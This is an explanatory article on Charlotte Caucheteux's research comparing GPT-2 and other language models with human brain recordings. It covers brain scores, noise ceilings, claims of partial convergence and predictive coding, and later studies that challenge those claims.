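# What Charlotte Caucheteux's research shows about the similarity between language models and the human brain

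## How a language model is compared with a brain

Charlotte Caucheteux, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, compares language models with the human brain. A language model is a neural network trained to predict words, or parts of words, from the text around them. Caucheteux did a doctorate at Meta AI, the research arm of Facebook's parent company, and at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. According to Caucheteux's web page, the advisers were Jean-Rémi King and Alexandre Gramfort. The thesis, *Language representations in deep learning algorithms and the brain* (2023), is from the University of Paris-Saclay. According to a profile on the recruiting site Stackforce, Caucheteux has worked at Google DeepMind since July 2025.

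In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, Caucheteux and King (2022) argued that language models come to resemble the brain, up to a point, as they get better at predicting words (partial convergence). In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) argued that the brain also predicts further ahead than these models do, and at more abstract levels. Both claims rest on correlations between recorded brain activity and the activity predicted from a language model's internal numbers, so their strength depends a good deal on what those correlations can detect.

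### Inside the model

In a short biography on the conference site Underline, Caucheteux describes comparing a language model's internal activations with those of the brain. Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer when it processes a word. This approach ignores the text the model writes, which is what most tests evaluate.

Much of the research uses GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It is a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar layers. Given the sentence "The cat is on the mat", GPT-2 first looks up each word (or piece of a word) in a table to get a list of numbers called an embedding. At this stage the embedding is static, meaning that "on" has the same embedding in every sentence.

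The list then passes through the model's layers. The version that Caucheteux and colleagues used has 12. In a step called attention, each layer compares the current word with the words before it, gives each of them a weight, and mixes information from them into the current word's list in proportion to those weights. It then runs the result through a small network that transforms it further. Every layer puts out 768 numbers per word. After a few layers, the list for "on" also reflects the cat and the verb, so it is now a contextual embedding and would be different in "the lights are on". The model uses the last layer's list to compute a probability for every possible next word. Training compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next, over millions of web pages, and adjusts the model's weights to make that word more likely.

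For a fair comparison, the model must not receive more of the text than the person has. So when Caucheteux and King analysed the brain's response to "on", they gave the model only the words up to that point, "The cat is on".

### Inside the head

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), one of three recording methods used in this literature, tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, about 3.5 millimetres across in the data for the 2022 paper, and scans them all every second or two. It locates activity precisely but records it slowly. The stories in the 2023 study ran at 2.54 words per second with one scan every 1.5 seconds, so each scan covers nearly four words.

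Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce, using sensors outside the head (273 in the 2022 data). It tracks the timing of brain activity to within milliseconds, but researchers have to estimate where in the brain a signal came from.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) is precise in both time and location, because the electrodes sit on the brain's surface or inside it. Only patients who need the surgery anyway can take part. In *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) published recordings from nine epilepsy patients, with 1,330 electrodes in total, who listened to half an hour of a radio story. Most of the electrode contacts were about two millimetres wide, and doctors chose their positions on clinical grounds alone, so coverage differs from patient to patient.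 The two papers by Caucheteux use fMRI and MEG, but two parallel studies used ECoG. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) used it alongside fMRI in *The neural architecture of language*, and Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) relied on it in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*.

### From activations to a brain score

Researchers first give the same text to a person and to the model. Recordings of the person's brain activity form a table *Y*, with a column for each voxel or sensor. The model's activations at one layer form a table *X*, with a row for each word and a column for each unit in the layer. The columns of the two tables can't be matched directly, because a single unit in the model doesn't correspond to any particular spot in the brain.

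Researchers instead fit an encoding model, a regression that predicts each voxel or sensor as a weighted sum of the model's units. The weights *W* come from one part of the data, the training set:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least-squares regression with an added term, λI (*I* is the identity matrix), that penalises large weights. The penalty is needed because a regression with many weights and little data can otherwise fit the noise in its training data almost perfectly and fail to predict new data. For fMRI, Caucheteux and King gave the regression five copies of the activations, delayed by 2 to 10 seconds, so that it could estimate the lag of the blood response. Their largest layers had 512 units, which makes 2,560 weights per voxel, and each person had read only 120 sentences of 9 to 15 words.

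For the same reason, the score has to come from text that played no part in the fitting. The analysts split the data into five parts, fit *W* on four of them, predict the brain's response to the fifth, and rotate until each part has served as the test. The brain score is the average correlation, on the held-out parts, between predicted and recorded activity:

R = corr(WX, Y)

A score of 1 would mean that predicted and recorded activity rise and fall together perfectly, and a score near 0 would mean that the model's activations don help predict the recorded activity. Researchers compute one score per voxel per person for fMRI, and one per sensor at each moment after a word appears for MEG. They still use much the same procedure on newer and bigger models, as in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*.

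The comparison uses a weighted sum because a more flexible method could predict the brain better without showing that the language model resembles it. The letters of a story already contain, in some form, everything a reader could get out of it, so a regression powerful enough to work out the grammar and meaning could predict the brain from the letters alone. The score would then mostly reflect the regression's work, not the language model's. Caucheteux and King therefore define a representation as linearly readable information, meaning information that a single neuron could extract by weighting and adding up its inputs. This excludes information that would take several more layers of processing to extract. A brain area might still share information with the model in a form that no weighted sum recovers, so a low score is only weak evidence that they share nothing.

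### The noise ceiling

Brain scores are small. In the 2022 paper, the middle layer of a typical transformer reached an average fMRI score of 0.048. Squaring this correlation gives the share of variance in the raw signal that the layer accounted for, which is roughly 0.2%.

Most of that signal, though, comes from the scanner, small movements, and brain activity unrelated to the text. To estimate how much of the signal can be predicted, researchers compute a noise ceiling. Whatever the text reliably causes in one brain should also appear in others, so Caucheteux and King ran the same regression as before but replaced the model's activations with the average brain responses of the other people who had read the same sentence. This gave an fMRI ceiling of 0.060, and 0.048 is 80% of it.

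"80% of the ceiling" and "0.2% of the variance" both correctly describe the same result, but they leave very different impressions. The 80% is a ratio of correlations and is easily confused with explained variance, for which the ratio is 64%. The correlation of 0.048 is an average over the whole cortex, including many areas that barely respond to language, and it is for responses to single words, without averaging over repeats. The effect is tiny but consistent across people, with a *p*-value below 10⁻⁹.

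A language model can score above the ceiling. In the MEG data, the same transformer layer scored 0.041, about double the ceiling of 0.020. This is probably because the ceiling is noisy too. Each person read 120 of the 400 sentences, so only about 30 people read any given one, and an average of 30 noisy recordings is still a noisy predictor. People's brains also differ in shape and position under the sensors. A language model's activations have neither problem. Caucheteux and colleagues call the ceiling "one possible upper bound".

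Ceilings also vary between datasets, which makes percentages hard to compare. Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. People often repeat this figure without giving the ceilings, which were 0.32 and 0.17. For comparison, Schrimpf and colleagues cite a ceiling of 0.82 for single-cell recordings in the primate visual system.

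| Data | Brain score *R* | Noise ceiling | Share of ceiling | Raw variance (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucheteux and King, fMRI, whole cortex | 0.048 | 0.060 | 80% | 0.2% |
| Caucheteux and King, MEG, all sensors | 0.041 | 0.020 | 205% | 0.2% |
| Caucheteux and colleagues, fMRI, best region | 0.23 | about 0.38 | 60% | 5% |
| Schrimpf and colleagues, fMRI, short passages | about 0.32 | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 10% |
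| Schrimpf and colleagues, ECoG, sentences | about 0.17 | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 3% |
| Schrimpf and colleagues, fMRI, stories | about 0.06 | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.4% |

The approximate values are calculated from the published percentages. The rows differ in method as well as in model. Schrimpf and colleagues looked only at parts of the brain that respond selectively to language, and they estimated their ceilings differently, from the reliability of each dataset. The dataset with the highest ceiling was also the one in which people saw every sentence three times. Brain scores are more reliable for comparing two models on the same recordings, because the noise is then the same for both, and most of the arguments about Caucheteux's claims depend on such comparisons.

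### Three meanings of "similar"

Suppose a model gets a high brain score. In what sense is it like the brain? There are at least three things one might mean:

- **Shared information.** The model's activations and the brain's responses carry some of the same facts about the text.
- **Shared computation.** The model and the brain go through similar steps to arrive at those facts.
- **Shared learning objective.** Both became what they are by getting better at the same task, such as predicting the next word.

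A brain score directly measures only shared information, and it doesn't identify which information is shared. For example, Caucheteux and King's language embeddings predicted activity in the early visual cortex, which processes simple visual features such as edges. Participants saw the words one at a time, with pauses between sentences, and the embeddings contain information such as a word's position in its sentence, which correlates with what the eyes receive. The prediction therefore doesn't show that the visual cortex understands sentences. In that region, adding the language embeddings to a purely visual model improved the fMRI predictions very little.

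Shared computation is a much stronger claim, because two systems can produce the same result in different ways. A slide rule and a pocket calculator, for example, agree on the product of two numbers but have almost nothing in common inside. In *Deep learning models to study sentence comprehension in the human brain*, Arana, Pesnot Lerousseau and Hagoort (2023) review the evidence and find that the brain's representation of word meaning does align with the contextual embeddings of neural networks. But they still consider it a challenge to establish the networks as models of the process of comprehension. Caucheteux and King list some large differences between transformers and the brain. The brain has recurrent wiring, in which signals loop back, while a transformer passes signals forward through its layers. The brain also learns from relatively few sentences, which it encounters in real situations,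 whereas a transformer learns from enormous quantities of text. Caucheteux and King add that a large enough transformer may in effect carry out recurrent computations, so the difference in wiring doesn't settle whether the computation is shared.

Evidence for a shared learning objective has to come from comparing many models rather than from a single brain score, because even untrained networks with random weights score above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models and found that those better at next-word prediction tended to have higher brain scores, whereas skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammaticality, showed no such relation. They suggest from this pattern that brains and models may share prediction as an objective.

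### Predictive coding

The 2023 paper draws on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain computes. It holds that the brain constantly predicts its own input at several levels and uses the errors to correct itself. In the version that *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes, the areas of the cortex form a hierarchy. Feedback connections carry predictions of upcoming activity in the level below, and feedforward connections carry the errors back up. The higher level then revises its prediction to reduce the error, giving more weight to reliable signals than to noisy ones. When a person listens to a story, the low levels might predict sounds while higher levels predict words or the course of the story. According to the review *Processing of Degraded Speech in Brain Disorders*, it is difficult to specify in detail beforehand how the brain would carry out these revisions.

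GPT-2 fits this description only loosely. It is trained to predict at a single level, the next word or piece of a word. Its prediction errors are used to adjust the model during training, but no error signals travel between its layers when the finished model reads a story. Caucheteux and colleagues tested one part of the theory, the idea that the brain predicts over several timescales and levels of abstraction at once.

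## Does learning to predict words make models resemble the brain?

In their 2022 paper, Caucheteux and King tested whether learning to predict words makes a language model more brain-like. They trained their own models from scratch, saved copies during training, and computed brain scores for every copy.

### 102 readers and 3,600 networks

The recordings came from 102 Dutch speakers, who each spent about an hour in an fMRI scanner and another hour under MEG. The 400 sentences were unconnected and appeared one word at a time, with each word on the screen for about a third of a second. Occasional yes/no questions checked that the participants were paying attention.

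Caucheteux and King used small transformers that differed in their number of layers (4, 8 or 12), units per layer (128, 256 or 512) and attention heads (4 or 8), and in their training task. Attention heads are parallel copies of the attention step. Half of the models predicted each word from the words before it, as GPT-2 does, and the other half filled in randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. These options give 36 architectures, although the paper also gives the number as 32.

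Every model learned from the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. Caucheteux and King saved a copy of each one at about 100 stages of training, from its initial random weights to roughly 35 passes through the text. This gave them 3,600 networks and, counting each layer separately, 32,400 sets of activations to compare with the brain. They also measured each network's accuracy, meaning how often its top guess was the right word in other Wikipedia text.

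Networks that predicted words more accurately had higher brain scores. The correlation between accuracy and brain score was strongest in the middle layers:

| Layers | fMRI | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Input | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Output | 0.63 | 0.78 |

These are correlations across networks. The brain scores themselves stayed below 0.06.

Accuracy goes up with training and also depends on architecture, so Caucheteux and King tried to separate the effects of the three. They fitted a random forest, a statistical method that averages many decision trees, to predict a network's brain score from its properties. They then scrambled one property at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling accuracy reduced the correlation between predicted and real scores the most, by 0.56 for fMRI and 0.51 for MEG. Architecture, training task and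 amount of training also mattered, but less.

### Why the convergence is only partial

Two results complicate this. First, the untrained networks, with only their initial random weights, scored 0.019 for fMRI and 0.018 for MEG, very roughly 40% of what a trained middle layer reached.

A random network can predict brain activity because it still assigns each word its own list of numbers and uses the same list whenever the word comes up. A regression can then learn which lists go with which brain responses. *Scale matters*, a study of epilepsy patients who listened to a podcast, supports this explanation. Its untrained model predicted brain activity best from the lowest layer, where the lists depend only on the word.

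The most accurate networks didn't have the highest brain scores. Among the models that predict the next word, fMRI scores peaked at an accuracy of 32% and MEG scores at 43%. The most accurate networks reached 46% and had significantly lower brain scores. Caucheteux and King speculate that transformers "overfit an inappropriate objective". On this view, much of what a model first learns about predicting words is also useful to the brain, but later the model gets better at something the brain doesn't do, or that is only part of what the brain does. They suggest that the brain may also make longer-range predictions, an idea the 2023 paper tests.

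### What the controlled training adds

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 ready-made models. Those that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over three datasets, though it wasn't significant for the ECoG data. Performance on the other language tasks, which came from a standard collection called GLUE, showed no such correlation. Training raised brain scores by 53% on average, compared with the same models with random weights.

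Ready-made models are hard to compare because they differ in many ways at once. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 and the best of the 43, predicts words better than an older model such as GloVe, which has only static embeddings, but it also has a different design, far more units and different training text. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that retraining many models on many tasks would have been too expensive. They add that engineers have spent years selecting designs that are good at language modelling, so even retraining might not remove the influence of language modelling.

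Caucheteux and King gave every model the same text, and only the weights changed between two stages of the same model. This is strong evidence that training on word prediction raises brain scores. But both of their training tasks were forms of word prediction. They didn't test models trained on other tasks, such as translation or labeling parts of speech, and those models might also have converged on the brain. The GLUE comparison doesn't fill this gap, because it measures what finished models can do, regardless of their training task.

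### A model with no words in it

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) examined how much of a brain score has to do with language. They reanalyzed the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing on the one in which people read passages of three or four sentences during fMRI.

Earlier studies had shuffled these sentences before dividing them into training and test data, so sentences from the same passage ended up in both. Because the fMRI signal changes slowly, neighbouring sentences produce similar responses whatever they are about, and a regression can predict the response to the third sentence of a passage from the responses to the second and fourth.

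To show how much this helps, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contains no linguistic information. It gives each sentence a numerical tag that overlaps only with the tags of nearby sentences in the same passage. With shuffled data, this model outscored GPT-2 XL. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments, and 63% in the other.

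They then kept whole passages together, so that the regression was tested on passages it had not been fitted to. Sentence length and position in the passage now accounted for nearly everything that an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain. For the trained model, those two features plus static word embeddings accounted for 81% and 90% of what it explained. That leaves a fairly small role for context, which transformers are supposed to be good at using. In the ECoG data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained. On the stories, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance.

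So the claim that models explain nearly 100% of the explainable variance doesn't show much about language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a recent review, still repeats it. But these datasets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues note that complex features might add much more with many hours of recordings per person.

Caucheteux and King avoided the shuffling problem by dividing their data into blocks of five sentences and never splitting a block between training and test. Word position could still have raised their scores, since the models' activations contain information about it and the brain's response may well change over the course of a sentence. But even random networks contain some of this information, so position can't easily explain why scores rose so much when the models were trained.

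### Do the best models still fall behind?

Caucheteux and King's largest models had 12 layers of 512 units, so they were smaller than the smallest GPT-2. If their most accurate networks scored lower on similarity to the brain because they had become too good at predicting words, models that predict words far better should score even lower.

Larger models generally predict brain activity better, though the gains can level off. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* found that brain scores kept rising with the logarithm of model size, for a total gain of about 15%. *Scale matters* used ECoG to compare models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable weights), and found that larger models did better up to a plateau at around 7 billion. A reviewer thought that scores fell after 13 billion, so the researchers tested this. They found a significant drop only in the 66-billion-parameter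 version of Meta's OPT, and no conclusive evidence of a decline in other model families.

In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that the fit to brain activity kept improving with model size, with no plateau, from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to a LLaMA model with 65 billion. They used fMRI recordings of 50 people reading science articles. Unusually, they predicted brain activity from the models' attention weights, which record how strongly each word draws on earlier ones, rather than from the activations. Larger models have more attention heads (64 in the largest LLaMA, 32 in the smallest), so the regression also had more inputs for those models.

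*From Language to Cognition* (2025) compared eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, and took the same number of units from each. With the number of inputs fixed this way, the average fit declined from 1 billion parameters to 6.9 billion. *Scale matters* also compressed all its models' activations to the same size, but there the larger models kept their advantage. The two studies used different models, recordings and ways of equalising the inputs, so it's hard to tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

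*From Language to Cognition* also comes closest to repeating Caucheteux and King's experiment with bigger models, because it followed the Pythia models through 34 stages of training. Brain scores hardly changed for the first 128 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion, and stayed roughly level up to 300 billion. The correlation between brain score and word prediction held only for about the first 2 billion tokens. Caucheteux and King's models were trained on almost 10 billion words, counting repeats, so their training may have stopped about where the plateau begins.

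These studies suggest that the drop comes from particular models and methods, while the levelling off during training is probably real. Reading times show more clearly that models can become too good at predicting words to resemble people. People slow down at words they don't expect, and *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) describes how better word prediction at first brings a model's probabilities closer to human reading times. The match gets worse again in stronger models, possibly because their memory of both the training text and the current passage far exceeds a person's.

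### From correlation to a shared objective

Many people take findings like these as evidence about how the brain works. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The better a model predicts words, the better its activations predict the brain.
2. This is because predicting words is what makes a model brain-like.
3. So the brain is trying to predict words too.

Schrimpf and colleagues come closest to making the whole argument. They call their findings strong evidence that the brain's language system "is optimized for predictive processing". Nancy Kanwisher, one of the group, was more careful in a news release, saying that the fit "very indirectly suggests" that the language system may be predicting what comes next, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Internal workings of next-word prediction models closely fit the human brain* (2021). Caucheteux and King do not take the third step. They conclude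 that models partly converge on brain-like representations, and they cite other research for the claim that the brain predicts words.

The first step holds up fairly well for small models and early training, but less well after that. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept it but dispute the inference from it to the brain. They collected 97 representations of language, mostly layers of different models. Some models predicted words, while others translated text or labelled parts of speech. Five people listened to about five hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner, and Antonello and Huth measured how well each representation predicted the listeners' brain activity.

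They first reproduced the usual result, finding a correlation of 0.847 between brain fit and next-word prediction. Then they measured how generally useful each representation was by testing how well a compressed version of it could predict the other 96 representations. This measure correlated with brain fit at 0.864, which isn't significantly different. Finally, they measured how well each representation could predict the activations of a model that translates English into German, and this correlated with brain fit at 0.780. If the first correlation showed that the brain processes language in order to predict words, this one would show that it processes English in order to translate it into German, even though none of the five participants spoke fluent German.

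Antonello and Huth propose that all of these measures have a common cause. Features such as parts of speech, the topic, and who "she" refers to help predict the next word, translate the sentence, and predict activity in a brain that understands it. Training on word prediction is a good way to discover these features, but it may not be the only way, and the brain may have acquired them for some other purpose.

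This is compatible with Caucheteux and King's experiment. Training on word prediction did make their models more brain-like, so the second step is true in that sense. But the third step requires evidence that other kinds of training don't work as well, and their experiment tested only word prediction.

Schrimpf and colleagues' GLUE result is some evidence against the common-cause explanation. If general usefulness explained the fit, we might expect models that do well on those tasks to have higher brain scores. But the researchers kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a linear readout for each task, which may not use everything a model has learned.

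In some newer results, better word prediction did not come with a better fit to the brain. Gao and colleagues included models tuned to follow instructions. The supplement to *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* shows that these were worse at predicting the test sentences than the original models of the same size. For example, the average prediction error was 4.88 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 5.38 for Alpaca, a tuned version of it. The tuned and original models did not differ in how well they fit the brain.

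*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, in which researchers trained models to lose their fit to brain recordings while aiming to preserve their language modelling. These models did worse on tests of linguistic competence than control models that had kept the fit. This is the expected result if brain scores depend on general knowledge of language and not just on skill at guessing the next word.

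Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2. The last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain represents such predictions, at least some part of the cortex should match that layer in ways it doesn't match earlier ones. They predicted brain activity from the ninth layer of the smallest GPT-2, from its last layer, the twelfth, and from both together. Adding the last layer to the ninth explained nothing extra anywhere in the cortex. Caucheteux and King had also found that the middle layers of their models predicted brain activity better than the output layers.

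Antonello and Huth argue only that high brain scores don't support predictive coding, because the scores would probably look much the same if the theory were false. They say none of this is evidence against the theory, since the brain may well predict words and fMRI may be too slow or too coarse to detect it.

A defender could reply that the brain predicts something more abstract than the next word, such as the meaning of what is coming, in which case GPT-2's last layer is the wrong place to look. Antonello and Huth find this "exceedingly plausible" but too vague to test as it stands. They ask people who hold this view to specify what the brain would be predicting and what result would prove them wrong.

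## Does the brain predict further ahead than language models?

Antonello and Huth asked what the brain predicts, if not the next word. In their 2023 paper, Caucheteux and colleagues had answered that the brain predicts the meaning of speech about three seconds ahead, and that some regions predict further ahead than others.

### Adding upcoming words to GPT-2

Caucheteux and her colleagues used fMRI recordings of 304 people, who had listened to an average of about 26 minutes of spoken stories. They predicted the recorded brain activity from GPT-2's activations in the eighth of its 12 layers. If the brain represents words that are still to come, and GPT-2 doesn't, adding information about those words to the activations should improve the prediction.

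So for each word they built a forecast window, made of GPT-2's activations for seven consecutive words from further on in the story. The resulting gain is the forecast score:

F(d) = R(X ⊕ X̃(d)) − R(X)

*R* is the brain score, *X* the activations for the current word, and *X̃(d)* the forecast window, whose last word is *d* words ahead. The symbol ⊕ means that the regression uses both sets of numbers side by side, after they are compressed to the same size.

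Caucheteux and colleagues tested distances from 10 words back to 30 words ahead. The forecast score was highest at eight words ahead, which is 3.15 seconds of speech, or about two scans. At that distance, the window raised the brain score by 23% (±9% across people). Replacing the window with random numbers gave no gain.

The peak at *d* = 8 reflects a window covering the second to the eighth upcoming word, not the eighth word alone. Some of the rise towards eight also comes from the window's width, because a seven-word window that ends fewer than seven words ahead has to include the current word, which is already in *X*. Supplementary tests support the claim better. Each upcoming word up to the tenth contributed significantly, and windows of about eight words worked best.

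A listener can't know the real upcoming words, so Caucheteux and colleagues also filled the window with GPT-2's own continuation of the story. The gains were similar, though smaller. The narrator never spoke many of these words, so the gains can't come entirely from the brain's response to hearing them. But GPT-2 bases its continuation on the story so far and will tend to stay on topic, so the window may help partly because it describes more fully what the person has just heard.

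### What each region seems to predict

The best forecast distance was longer in frontal areas than in temporal ones, as a hierarchy of predictions would imply, but the differences were small. In the inferior frontal gyrus, for example, it was only 0.9 words longer than in the front of the superior temporal sulcus. That is about a third of a second, much less than the 1.5 seconds between scans, and the difference is detectable only as an average over many people.

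Caucheteux and colleagues then varied the GPT-2 layer, assuming that deeper layers hold more abstract and contextual information. On average, the best layer for the angular gyrus, a parietal area, was 2.5 layers deeper than the best layer for Heschl's gyrus, which handles basic features of sound.

To separate meaning from grammar, Caucheteux and her colleagues generated ten alternative continuations for each point in the story, with the same grammatical structure as the real one but different content, such as "remains so true" and "appears so small". Averaging GPT-2's activations over the ten keeps the syntax they share, and subtracting this average from the real activations leaves mostly meaning. The semantic forecast score peaked at a distance of eight words and the syntactic one at five. These data show no sign of long-range syntactic prediction. Adding distant syntactic windows even lowered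 the brain score, probably because it gave the regression more inputs without more information.

If GPT-2 lacks something because of its training objective, a different objective should make it more brain-like. Caucheteux and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia to predict both the next word, as usual, and the original GPT-2's eighth-layer activations for the word eight positions ahead. Compared with further training on next-word prediction alone, training on both tasks raised brain scores by more than 2% in frontal and parietal areas, with no significant gain in auditory areas.

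The direction of this result fits the theory. The gain is far below 23%, but the comparison is a little unfair to the theory, because the 23% came from supplying the real upcoming words, while the retrained model had only the preceding words, as a listener does.

Caucheteux and colleagues list three limits of their study. fMRI is too slow to study predictions about units smaller than words. It is also unclear exactly what each brain region represents and predicts. Finally, they call the retrained model "rudimentary", and researchers would have to scale it up and test it on language tasks to find out whether greater similarity to the brain makes a model more useful.

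### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein and colleagues looked for prediction on a finer timescale. They first measured how well people can guess the next word by having volunteers read the transcript of a podcast story and type a guess for each upcoming word, collecting 50 guesses per word. On average, 28% of the guesses were right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 tended to give higher probabilities to the words that people guessed correctly more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

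The nine epilepsy patients only had to listen to the story. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a separate encoding model for each moment from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. Even static embeddings predicted activity up to 800 milliseconds before the patients heard the word. Goldstein and colleagues took this pre-onset encoding as direct evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words.

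Goldstein and colleagues supported this with words that GPT-2 predicted incorrectly. After "our story begins deep in the", its top guess was "ocean", but the next word was "rainforest". For such words, brain activity beforehand fitted the embedding of the wrong guess, while activity afterwards fitted that of the word the patients heard. Activity before a word was also higher when GPT-2's prediction was more confident. About 400 milliseconds after the word began, activity was higher if GPT-2 had given that word a lower probability, which the researchers interpret as surprise.

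Contextual embeddings gave a significant fit at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, compared with 160 for static embeddings. To check that context was responsible, Goldstein and colleagues swapped the embeddings of different occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence got the embedding of "monkey" from another. This made the fit substantially worse.

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the brain and language models share three principles: both predict the next word, measure surprise when it arrives, and represent words in context. The 2023 paper has nearly the opposite emphasis, because it presents next-word prediction as what makes GPT-2 unlike the brain. But the two are compatible, since a brain could predict both the next word and the gist of the next few seconds. Goldstein and colleagues also think the brain probably has further objectives at other timescales.

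Both papers also rely on the inference that if the embedding of an upcoming word helps predict brain activity, the brain must already be representing something about that word (pre-activation).

### The same signs without a brain

This conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because neighbouring words carry information about each other. When someone hears "Sherlock Holmes", for example, a regression can learn to associate the embedding of "Holmes" with the brain's response to "Sherlock" because the two words often occur together. It can then predict brain activity from before the listener heard "Holmes", even if the listener expected nothing.

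Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested how much such links (stimulus dependencies) can explain. They first reproduced Goldstein's results in MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Embeddings predicted brain activity before a word began, and did so 17%, 25% and 46% better for predictable words in the three listeners.

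Then they replaced the brain recordings with either the sequence of static word embeddings or the sound of the speech, described by its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands. Both signs of prediction appeared again, although neither the embeddings nor the sound can predict anything. The same signs also appeared in the words and sounds of the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

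Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They removed repeated word pairs and, in another analysis, removed information about the previous word from each embedding. Pre-onset encoding remained after both corrections. But when Schönmann and colleagues applied similar corrections and tried to predict the sound, the effect also remained. The corrections change the embeddings but not the recording, which still contains the sound of the earlier words (or the brain's response to them). As long as an embedding identifies its word, a regression can relearn what usually comes before it.

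A second MEG dataset supports the same conclusion. Its 27 participants heard computer-generated speech, and predictability had no reliable effect on pre-onset encoding in either the brain or the sound.

The same explanation could apply to the wrong guesses, which Schönmann and colleagues don't count among their two signs of prediction. GPT-2 guessed "ocean" from the words "deep in the", so the embedding of "ocean" probably carries more information about those words than the embedding of a surprising word like "rainforest" does. The embedding of "ocean" could then fit the brain's response to those words better, whether or not the patient was thinking of an ocean.

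Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the study, calls this route to pre-onset encoding a "mirage". Schönmann and colleagues say they don't question that the brain predicts, since there is plenty of other evidence for it, such as people's sensitivity to how predictable a word is. When a reviewer objected that dependencies might explain only part of the effect, Schönmann's team replied that they were asking what should count as evidence. They proposed that pre-onset encoding in the brain should count only if it exceeds what a passive control, such as the sound, produces. Their own MEG results don't pass this test, though they think less noisy ECoG recordings might.

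They did not test the forecast score, but it is open to a similar objection because it also uses activations for words that come later in the same story. Subtracting *R(X)* removes what the current word's activations explain, but not every link between the upcoming words and those just heard. An obvious next step would be to compute forecast scores for the sound of the stories.

Feghhi and colleagues' finding that shuffled data inflate brain scores does not apply to the 2023 paper, which divided the recordings into contiguous blocks. Samuel Nastase, one of Goldstein's co-authors, confirmed this in a peer review published among the *Open reviews* (2025). He wrote that Goldstein and colleagues had also used contiguous blocks, but their paper describes a random split of the words.

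### The forecast test in faster recordings

In *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2025) tested the forecast idea more directly. They adapted the 2023 analysis to MEG recordings of people listening to the Sherlock Holmes stories and ECoG recordings of people listening to the podcast used in Goldstein's study. Both methods are fast enough to distinguish a response to the current word from a response to the next one.

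Adding the next word's embedding did not improve the fit when the current word began. The improvement came about 250 milliseconds later. Words were 230 to 240 milliseconds apart on average, so by then the listener was already hearing the next word. Embeddings of words further ahead likewise improved the fit only once the listener was hearing those words. Embeddings of previous words, by contrast, improved the fit from the start of the current word.

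Azizpour and colleagues also asked whether activity before a word resembles the activity the word later evokes. They fitted an encoding model at the peak of the response, about 300 milliseconds after the word began, and applied it to earlier moments. It worked only shortly before the word, and even that small overlap disappeared when they removed the part of the earlier activity that was correlated with the later activity. Pre-onset encoding itself remained, so they conclude that it doesn't reflect pre-activation.

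One reason fMRI may give a different answer is that the 2023 paper combined the activations for all the words in each 1.5-second scan, as Azizpour and colleagues point out. They put this at about eight words, but it is really about four. Their argument still holds, because a combination of four words still reflects the general meaning of a passage more than any single word. The blood response is also slow, so by the time the response to a word shows up in the scans, the person may have heard the next eight words. The regression's time delays can only roughly sort out which words caused which response.

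*Language Reconstruction with Brain Predictive Coding from fMRI Data* (2024) describes a similar forecast test, in which the gain again rose and then fell with distance. That test took the current-word activations from only the first word in each scan, so adding up the words can't be the only source of the effect. But it still used fMRI recordings, which have the same slow response.

Azizpour and colleagues concede that fMRI may be detecting anticipated meaning rather than anticipated words. That is close to what Caucheteux and colleagues claim, since they found that semantic forecasts reached furthest ahead. If so, the MEG and ECoG results are much stronger evidence against the idea that the brain predicts the next eight words than against the idea that it expects the story to go in a certain direction.

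One peer reviewer of *Reassessing prediction in the brain* argued that the brain may store a prediction in a different format from a word it has heard, for example as a compressed summary or a set of probabilities. Activity before and after the word would then look different even if the brain had predicted it. Azizpour and colleagues accepted this objection to comparing activity before and after the word, but replied that the forecast test doesn't assume any particular format. If the brain represented upcoming words in any way that a weighted sum could pick up, they said, adding the words' embeddings should have helped before the listener heard them.

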